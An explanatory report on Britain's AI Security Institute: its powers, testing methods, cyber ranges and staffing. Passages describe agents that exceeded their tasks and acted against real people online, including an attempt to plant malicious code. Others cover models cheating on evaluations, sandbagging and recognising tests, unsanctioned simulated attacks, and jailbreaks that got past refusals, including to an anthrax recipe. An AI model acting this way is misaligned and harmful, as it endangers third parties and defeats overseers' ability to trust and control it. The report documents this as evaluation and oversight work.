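# National AI security institutes: remit, expertise and the speed of government response

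## What is a national AI security institute, and what may it do?

A national AI security institute is a public body that tests the most capable AI models and advises ministers on the models' risks. Britain set up the first in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Other governments copied the idea. *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI policies, lists the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore.

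These bodies test frontier models, which are models at or near the limit of what any current system can do. The companies that train them, called developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Frontier models need testing because they are general-purpose systems, able to perform a wide variety of tasks. Along with many harmless abilities, a model may acquire some in training that its developer did not set out to create, such as finding security holes in a computer network or guiding a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. Nobody knows how far such an ability goes until somebody tests the model.

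### Why governments wanted their own testers

In 2023 most of the people testing AI models worked for the companies that had made them. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) presented to Parliament, objected that developers' tests followed no common standard of quality and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. The government's press release for the launch, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, said developers should not be "marking their own homework". The government moved quickly because of ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had released a year earlier. Michelle Donelan, then the science and technology secretary, called it a "Sputnik moment" in her foreword to the founding paper, which gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise from rapid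 advances in AI.

DSIT also argued that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because such tests need very sensitive knowledge. A developer can check whether its model answers questions about nerve agents, but it cannot easily judge whether an answer would fill a gap that only government weapons scientists know exists. Peter Kyle (2025), writing as technology secretary to the chair of the Commons science committee, said that AISI assesses these abilities in models together with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. Of the reasons for having a state tester, this is probably the hardest to rebut, since no private auditor could easily take over the work.

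Finally, the department argued that governments would be able to write effective rules for AI only if they understood the technology better than they did in 2023.

### How a tester differs from a regulator

A regulator makes or enforces binding rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, must authorise a medical device that runs on AI before its maker can market it, and can later order a recall, require new labelling or withdraw the authorisation (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). AISI can do none of this. DSIT wrote in the founding paper that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not designate any system as safe, and that it would not be responsible for decisions to release models. Its tests were to serve as an early warning system.

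In October 2026, Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, used the history of factory regulation to argue that laws need institutions with the expertise to act on them. In the early nineteenth century, said Narayan (2026) in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Parliament passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state had no means of enforcing them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison also counts against his argument, because AISI has more than a hundred technical experts but, unlike the inspectors, no statute to enforce.

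The difference matters in practice when a risk needs a response. Somebody has to notice the risk, assess it, decide what to do and then act, and each step in this response chain requires something different.

| Step | What it takes | Who can do it in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Access to the model, and people who know what to look for | The developer; AISI, if the developer lets it in |
| Assess | Tests, and a judgement of how serious the results are | The developer; AISI, with the defence and cyber security agencies |
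| Decide | Authority to choose a response | The developer, on releasing its own model; ministers and Parliament, on public policy |
| Act | Control of the model, or legal power over whoever controls it | The developer; Parliament, by passing a law; regulators, within the powers they already hold |

A body without powers can notice and assess, but it then depends on others to act, as the events of late November 2026 show. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they were highly uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they pointed to AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models and saw no reliable evidence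 that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

The decision then lay with Burnham. According to 10 Downing Street's release *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he chose to set up a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, to campaign for an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and to ask the companies to be transparent and responsible. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which does impose legal duties, but on the likely victims of an attack, such as energy, water and health services, and on data centres and IT providers. He announced no new duty on developers to submit their models for testing.

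A risk can be found and fixed without any law. AISI passes its findings to developers, and a developer may fix a weakness before release. Narayan described this work in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the December 2025 announcement by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) of AISI's first report on trends in AI capabilities. But the developer both decides on the fix and carries it out. If it prefers to release the model as it stands, AISI can only object. The trends report kept to assessment, and DSIT stated that it was not meant to make policy recommendations.

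### How the UK institute began, and what it rests on

AISI grew out of a taskforce on AI models that the government had started in April 2023 and later named the Frontier AI Taskforce. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government turned the taskforce into an institute on 2 November 2023, as the first international AI Safety Summit closed at Bletchley Park. Ian Hogarth, who was not a minister, stayed on as chair. DSIT kept the taskforce's work on finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the country's AI capabilities, as Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. The government thus gave testing and promotion to separate teams, though both still belonged to one department.

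The founding paper gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems before and after release, researching AI safety, and passing information between developers, governments, researchers and the public. DSIT included research because it expected that tests alone might never be able to assess every risk. Competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what rival developers tell one another, and DSIT hoped the institute could act as a go-between that all of them trusted. The paper specified that this sharing would be voluntary.

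The secretary of state created the institute by ministerial decision, not through an Act of Parliament. It therefore lacks a statutory footing, meaning an existence and a set of duties that a minister cannot change alone. It receives models before release "under voluntary agreements with major AI developers", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. As a result, according to Rost, AISI cannot compel a developer to disclose anything, require changes to a model or block a release that it considers unsafe. It also cannot fine anyone, because a public body needs a legal power to impose a penalty.

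Rost scored each arrangement in the comparison on six tests drawn from political theory. On corrigibility, meaning whether an outside body has the authority to correct or halt an AI system, Rost rated the FDA "strong" and AISI "failing". AISI did better on accountability, where Rost rated it "adequate" because it publishes its evaluations and gives away its testing software. Rost concedes that another analyst might judge some cases differently, but the "failing" rating is hard to dispute because it follows from the regime being voluntary and doesn't depend on how well the institute works.

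The lack of a statute also makes the institute's own position less secure. Ministers can rename it, narrow its remit or move it to another department without legislation from Parliament, and they have done all three.

### Which department it belongs to

It has become unclear which government department the AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to. Its website describes it as a research organisation within DSIT, as did the page on which the directors' letter appeared on 30 November 2026. But an article that autumn on Mondaq, a site for lawyers' commentary, described DSIT as a department that "no longer exists".

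The commentary is right. Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026 and broke up DSIT within days. According to the UK government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy and the AI Security Institute (AISI) go to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government. Science and innovation go to the business department, and online safety and digital services go to the culture department. The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reported that he was merging DSIT into the business department, which would wrongly suggest that AISI had gone there as well.

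The fact sheet gave no date for the transfer, and the wider break-up of DSIT remained unclear for some weeks. Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) reports that on 6 August Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, said ministers had still not confirmed press reports of where DSIT's teams would go. The line on the website is out of date, because by September the Cabinet Office was clearly in charge of AISI. A Cabinet Office spokesperson answered for the institute in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, and the department announced the appointment of the institute's new vice-chair.

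### The change of name

Kyle announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. He said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's scientists still wanted to know how AI could undermine human control. He also told the institute to test both closed and openly published models, wherever they came from.

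He was equally definite that AISI would not look into freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias or discrimination. He said its staff were scientists, not politicians.

Critics objected that these are harms the public cares about. For example, an AI system that discriminates against job applicants by race can harm many people without threatening national security. Rost argues that excluding bias, discrimination and wider social harms raises the question of whose concerns the institute serves, and makes it harder for the people affected to have a say. The government replied that the institute's focus had not really changed. In the written statement published as the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle told both Houses that the name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Other parts of his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation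 Challenge and work on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems work as they should.

The 2023 documents do not support the word "always". The founding paper listed four priorities for testing. Three fit the new name well: abilities that help criminals or hostile states, the strength of a system's protections, and loss of human control. The other was societal impacts, under which DSIT named biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms and psychological effects. The launch press release also said the institute would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to loss of control. Kyle could fairly say that security had been most of the plan, but he did narrow it.

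How much actual work stopped is harder to tell. The institute has gone on studying how AI models persuade people, a subject that stood under both misuse and societal impacts in 2023, and its website features a large study of it that appeared in the journal *Science*. The OECD's register describes the renaming as a broadening of the mandate. That holds for crime, where the institute gained a team, and it does not hold for bias. (The register also dates the change to January 2025, a month too early.)

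Another criticism concerned the security work itself. Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, welcomed the signs that AISI might examine the use of frontier models in defence. But she feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would lead to such systems being declared safe before they were ready, and she wanted evaluation kept apart from partnerships with industry. The government had given her some reason for concern. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed AISI, announced the institute's new name in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The same release announced the department's agreement with Anthropic, whose models AISI tested, on using AI to help the economy grow.

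### Who else deals with AI risk in Britain

AISI is one of several public bodies that work on AI security. It draws on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, the national technical authority on cyber security, including the security of AI. The centre has said that the country should prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical national infrastructure within two years. AISI also works with the Laboratory for AI Security Research. The Bank of England has begun to warn of risks from frontier models in finance.

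Britain has no general AI law or AI regulator, so binding rules come from the sector regulators. Successive governments have relied on these bodies to apply their existing powers to AI within their sectors, as City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* described in December 2025. Ofcom, the communications regulator, deals with chatbots where online safety law covers them, and the Financial Conduct Authority deals with AI in the firms it supervises. DSIT maintained at the time that this framework could keep pace with the technology.

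Regulation by sector suits harms that arise in a particular use of AI. It suits frontier models less well, because a model that can help with a cyber-attack has that ability before any bank or broadcaster adopts it, when no sector regulator is clearly responsible for it. AISI is the public body that examines models at that stage, but unlike the regulators it has no powers. Labour's election manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. More than a year into the government's term, the LabourList opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that no bill had followed. In October 2026 Narayan said only that the government would legislate "wherever necessary", while a member of the House of Lords was seeking to amend the cyber security bill to give AISI statutory powers.

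### To whom the institute answers

AISI answers to ministers, and its reporting line to the Prime Minister has become shorter. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) records that in August 2025 Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, reporting directly to him and to the technology secretary. Since July 2026 the institute has been part of the department that supports the Prime Minister, and the minister for AI attends Cabinet. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung gave up her two full-time posts at the end of September to become vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new unit at the centre of government.

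This closeness gets a warning heard quickly. The directors dated their letter 29 November, and Burnham cited it to a parliamentary committee the next day. But the government set up the AI Taskforce to drive its overall AI strategy and unlock opportunities for growth, so the people who weigh AISI's advice have other aims that may conflict with it.

Parliament hears from the institute mainly through ministers. Kyle explained the renaming by letter to the chair of the science committee and promised to keep both Houses informed. Members can question the Prime Minister, as Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, did in September 2026 after a report that Anthropic had withheld a model from AISI. MPs could read the directors' letter in November because Burnham asked the institute to publish it. No law obliges AISI to report to Parliament. Rost points out that, as a result, nobody has a duty to tell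 Parliament or the public when a developer refuses to let the institute test a model before release.

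## How does the institute test a model, and what can the results tell a government?

AISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. By the end of 2025 it had voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI and a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 it added an agreement with Microsoft. These agreements don't guarantee steady access to models. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (ITPro, October 2026) reported that the institute had access to major US models before release "once again", after a period without it.

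Institutes can get access to a model more easily once it is on the market. In July 2026 AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, examined Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 16 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model weaker at cyber-attack than the leading US models. The institutes published the assessment before Moonshot had made the model available for anyone to download. A test after release can inform governments and the public, but it comes too late for the developer to fix anything before users have access to the model.

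### The steps of an evaluation

The developer first gives AISI a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in its training. Customers may later get a different version. Developers usually add classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests, and they let AISI switch these off. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that this is done to measure the most a model can do. A criminal who got round the filters, or a state that stole the model, could use the same abilities.

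The testers may then have only a few days. AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched the model in the middle of that month, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. A typical attempt at AISI's hardest cyber test took the model about 15 hours. Twelve attempts in a row would have taken more than a week, so AISI must have run several at once. Running attempts in parallel saves time, but someone still has to judge whether the results are genuine, which is harder to speed up.

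In its first two years AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its publications in 2026 cover at least ten newer models.

For each model, the testers choose tasks that represent a particular risk. Some tasks concern chemistry and biology, some concern persuasion, and some test whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. In cyber security, AISI began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window. It moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into one system and retrieve hidden text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the institute then began to build its own simulated networks because the public challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and lacked the monitoring that a defender would have in place.

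The testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. They give the model a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and work through a long task, and a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Changing the budget alone can change the result. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and all six on every attempt when AISI lifted the limit. AISI keeps this low limit when it compares models over time because without it the best models succeed so often that the tests can no longer measure their ability.

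AISI scores the results by comparing the model with human experts. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks in its standard cyber set and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then uses the model's success rates to estimate a time horizon, the length of task (in expert time) that the model would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. The measure is less reliable for stronger models, because only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more and AISI has few human timings for them.

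A score can also mislead if the model cheated to get it. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Testers therefore review the transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as well as counting its successes.

The findings then go to the developer and to ministers. Three or four days of testing just before a launch probably give a developer time to adjust a filter, but not to retrain a model. Ministers can use a result quickly. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and on 15 April the cabinet minister Liz Kendall published an open letter to business leaders. She wrote that AISI had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed" (Computer Weekly, *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*). She asked the business leaders to discuss cyber risk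 regularly in their boardrooms and to rehearse their response to an attack.

AISI can publish its test results after a model is already available to the public. It published its main results on GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued accompanying advice.

### Inspect, the institute's testing software

AISI wrote its own software for running evaluations, called Inspect, and made it open source in April 2024. Inspect gives a model tasks, lets it use tools, supports exchanges of several turns and can have a second model grade the answers. AISI added dozens of ready-made evaluations in November 2024 and a toolkit for running AI agents inside sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) in August 2025. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools. By early 2026 AISI had also added Inspect Scout,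 a program for analysing transcripts.

AISI uses Inspect for its own work, and any developer, university or foreign institute can download and use it too. Shared software makes results easier to compare, since two teams that use different scaffolds or grading methods can get different scores for the same model. It also lets outsiders look for faults in the method, such as unreliable grading by a second model. In 2025 AISI published a statistical method for checking how reliable such graders are.

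Outsiders still cannot repeat every test. They would need the same tasks and the same version of the model with its filters off, and developers give that version only to testers they trust.

### The Last Ones

Capture-the-flag challenges test one skill at a time. An attack on a real company takes dozens of steps across many machines, and a model that can complete each step separately may still fail to connect them. A cyber range, a simulated computer network, lets testers measure how well a model performs across the whole attack.

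AISI built a test range called The Last Ones around a 32-step attack on a small company's network, from a first look around to complete control, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving as it approached that limit.

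Within weeks Anthropic gave AISI a newer checkpoint of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. If the two versions had been equally able and had finished nine times between them, the newer one would still have led by at least this much nearly one time in five. Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an attack on industrial control systems, gave better evidence of progress. The earlier checkpoint had failed there, and the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that a new version of an existing model can change its estimates as much as a new model can. This complicates pre-release testing, because a developer may continue training a model after the testers have finished.

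The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects. The network had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. It said it could not tell how the model would do against a well-defended network.

### Zero Energy

The institute built its next ranges to answer that question. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI designed it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the NCSC helped review the security architecture. The network has separate domains for the company's offices, administrators and researchers, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its protections include encrypted or signed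 internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and automated defences on individual computers. The model starts without a password and must gain administrative control of the research domain.

Zero Energy's designers planted no route to the target, so nobody knew whether one existed. This is the main change from earlier ranges such as The Last Ones, where a model had to discover a path that the designers had laid.

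| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network | Small company, weakly defended | Small research company, hardened |
| Route to the target | Planted, in 32 steps | None planted |
| Defences | No active defenders or defensive tools | Automated protection, no security team |
| Results | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10, newer version 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed attempts; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

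GPT-6.2 Astra made twelve attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Some headlines gave the time as five hours, based on the fastest attempt, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra had a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429, though a fault in AISI's equipment cut short that model's twelfth attempt.

AISI had not expected any model released in 2026 to solve the range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The testers were also surprised that both versions of Astra formed hypotheses, designed experiments to check them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do on any earlier range.

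The range was easier than its designers intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal servers from the start, although they still had no password. AISI had also turned off a built-in Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from recent months. The network had no cloud services or real users, whereas most companies have both. These weaknesses make the result less impressive than "hardened network" suggests, but they don't fully account for it, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

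Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reported that AISI regards its findings as support for OpenAI's own classification of the two models. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the "Critical" level of cyber risk if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy is close to a direct test of the second condition. It provides little evidence about the first, because no simulation can stand in for many real systems.

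### How long does a test stay informative?

The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. Infobae reported that the institute fears that, at this rate, models may be able to solve new ranges before it finishes building them.

Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which went on to solve the much harder Zero Energy, came out five months later, as CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* noted. If a team had started on a replacement range the day Mythos Preview completed the old one, and taken five months to build it, a model able to solve the new range would have been released at about the time it was finished. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, by the time a range that takes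 five months to build is ready, models can handle tasks about twice as long as when its designers began.

A government learns most from a test that some models pass and others fail. Making a range so hard that every current model fails would give no warning until one passed. Something like this happened with Zero Energy, where the success rate went from zero with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, to 100% with GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The Last Ones gave better warning because AISI counted how many of the 32 steps each model completed. Anyone following the averages could see models getting further before one reached the end.

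Counting steps is harder when a range has no set route, but time and cost can partly substitute. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy every time, but the median cost of doing so fell by about 60% from the first model to the second, so the range can still show progress. AISI also plans to test other developers' models on it, which will help to show how far those developers are behind OpenAI. However, Zero Energy can no longer show how much more the strongest model could do.

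The next version will keep the models further from the internal network and use two starting points, one outside it and one inside. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI wants to test separately what a model can do to get in and what it can do once inside. Separate results would be more useful than a single pass or fail, and the new design would also fix the fault in the router.

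### The 122 runs of July 2026

Cyber ranges measure what a model can do when someone instructs it to attack. In July 2026, AISI accidentally learned something about what models may do without such an instruction.

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two ranges. In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, so nine runs out of 43 is not a reliable guide to how often Mythos 5 misbehaves.

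In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but in several cases harm was avoided only because the people involved were alert. The institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first action, and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

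AISI partly blamed its own test setup. It had deliberately left internet access open and the developers' filters off, and it had not told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve legitimately. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admitted that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. These conditions don't fully explain the agents' behaviour, because some went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

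The evidence suggests that the incidents were not a publicity stunt to show off the developers' powerful new products, though the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators wondered whether they were. AISI's account is embarrassing to AISI, and GitHub, the software platform where much of the activity took place, confirmed that some of it broke its terms of service. AISI also said it intended to have METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI models, review the case.

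The findings show a government that capable agents can do such things without being told to, but how likely they are to do so elsewhere is unknown. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and it found mixed evidence on whether they thought the whole exercise was fictional. If an agent believed everything around it was simulated, its actions would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

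The institute has since begun to study this behaviour deliberately, and in September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI has also tightened its security, running Zero Energy with no internet connection and separately monitoring the models to keep them within the test. However, a model without internet access may achieve less than it could in a criminal's hands. AISI had originally given its agents access because a capable human attacker would have it too.

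### Why a good result does not mean that a model is safe

Tests can reveal a danger but cannot rule one out. A model that breaks into a network once has shown that it can, but a failure shows only that these testers did not get it to succeed with this scaffold, this budget and this many attempts. Infobae reported AISI's caution that GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, might do so with more time, more computing power or a different set-up. The Jakarta Post quoted the institute as saying that its findings on both Astra models "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". AISI therefore has good reason for refusing to certify any system as safe.

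The testers' skill limits what they find. Someone with a better scaffold or more money, or a human expert who steers the model, may get further with it. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, although this may matter more in the near term than what the models can do alone.

A model may also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. To do this deliberately, it would first have to recognise the test. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research, despite precautions against this. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may also behave less well elsewhere. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging, but until such methods are reliable, a poor score from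 a very capable model deserves some suspicion.

Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. A model that cheats may get a score it has not earned, and a fault in a range can make the task easier, as the router did in Zero Energy. The reliability of a score as a floor on the model's ability therefore depends on how well the testers check the set-up and the transcripts. On Zero Energy, the floor holds only for a model that starts with some access to the internal network, not for one that has to get in from outside.

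Even a sound result does not show how a model would fare against active defenders. Zero Energy had automated defences, but nobody watched the alerts or cut off machines that were under attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results offered no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI had said in April that it would build ranges with real-time incident response, and a government needs results from such ranges before it can judge the danger to well-run organisations. But Haigh also said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, and he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided.

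Tests with the filters off show what is at stake if the safeguards fail, but they don't describe the product that customers use. AISI separately tests how easily the safeguards fail. In February 2026 it published an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems. These are prompts that get round a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. Ministers will overestimate the immediate risk if they hear only that a dangerous ability exists, and underestimate it if they hear only that the public version refuses dangerous requests.

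Safeguards also protect only as long as the developer controls the model. When a developer publishes the trained model itself, known as an open-weight model, anyone can download it and run it without the developer's filters. According to Help Net Security, Haigh said AISI's work suggested that such models trail the frontier by four to six months, and he expected some with abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027. The most practical use of a result like Zero Energy may be to help a government estimate roughly how long it has before an ability that a few companies now control becomes available to anyone. In the meantime, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to fix weaknesses in systems exposed to the internet within hours.

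A government would need an argument as well as test scores to conclude that a model is safe. Since 2024 AISI has worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. One of its templates helps developers argue that a model lacks the ability to carry out cyber-attacks. After Zero Energy, that argument will be very hard to make for a model of Astra's class. Its developer has to argue instead that the safeguards will hold and that nobody will steal the model.

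## Where does the institute's expertise come from, and can it be kept?

AISI staff have to judge whether a developer's safety argument holds, and no single profession trains people for that. Machine-learning engineers know how to draw out a model's full ability. Cyber specialists design the simulated networks used in tests and read the transcripts to see whether a model carried out a real attack or cheated. Biologists and chemists judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon, since a recipe that alarms an engineer may leave out the hardest step. AISI also needs people who know how government makes decisions, including which minister can act on a finding and how soon.

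One test can need several of these skills. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, described four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a recipe. Getting past the refusal took engineering skill, but judging whether the recipe would work requires a biologist.

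Few people have more than one of these skills. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 specialists about how to detect AI systems operating outside human control. It concludes that no single discipline could do this, and that neither AI safety researchers nor open-source investigators currently train for the overlap. AISI therefore has to build mixed teams, and it has recruited leaders from both intelligence and the AI industry. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in early 2026, came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, where he had been chief AI officer. Jade Leung had led the governance team at OpenAI.

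### Staff, pay and budget

When Ian Hogarth arrived as chair in June 2023, the department employed one AI researcher. Within about a year AISI had hired more than 30 technical researchers, and DSIT (2026) reported over 100 technical staff in its annual report. The Indian Express's figure of roughly 100 employees in total is probably a little low, since AISI also employs managers and policy staff.

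Most of the AI Security Institute's offers to technical staff fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to its advert *Expression of Interest*. At the top level, staff receive a base salary of £74,605 and a technical allowance of £70,395. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base salary. The institute advertised the post of director at £100,000 to £162,500 in *Director AISI*.

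AI developers pay far more than AISI. The Indian Express reported that many of AISI's staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages. AISI's top technical salary is worth about $195,000, which is about a tenth of a package of $2 million a year.

The pay gap is probably widening. Jobg8's *Research Scientist*, an older advert, has the same five salary levels as the current one. The base salary at the lowest level has risen from £35,720 in Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* to £39,850 in the current advert, but the total is still £65,000 to £75,000. AISI seems to have cut the allowance as the base rose, so staff gained a better pension but no extra pay.

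AISI's budget could cover higher salaries. DSIT set aside £240 million for AISI in its research settlement for the four years to March 2030, or £60 million a year. Mint's *AI oversight* gives the annual budget as about £66 million. If 100 technical staff all earned the top salary, their pay and pensions would cost about £17 million a year. Civil-service pay policy therefore seems to limit salaries more than the budget does.

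Much of the remaining money can go on computing power. In July 2026 AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). AISI has also committed more than £15 million in grants, which give it some access to outside expertise.

The autumn 2026 Budget added another £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association. If the government spreads the money over the same four years, AISI's annual budget will rise by half. (The Indian Express gave the institute's total backing as £360 million. That report predates the Budget, so the figure probably consists of the £240 million and earlier funding, and the new money would come on top.)

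More money will not produce more specialists straight away. The same Budget gave £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £70 million to a centre for finding software vulnerabilities. Both will want to hire the biologists and cyber specialists AISI also needs.

### How AISI hires faster than the rest of the civil service

The law requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. A department must advertise a post, let anyone eligible apply and judge the applicants against the same criteria. This makes it harder for ministers to give jobs to their friends, but it takes time. In AI, recruits normally start work a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). A candidate with an offer from a developer is unlikely to wait months for a government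 job with a lower salary.

The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil-service hiring, can exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the service justify it. Its *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives AI as an example of a field in which the civil service "simply struggles to recruit". For most grades, departments can approve exceptions of up to two years themselves, according to a letter to heads of department (Civil Service Commission, 2024). They need the Commission's approval first for appointments at Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service, normally director level, and above.

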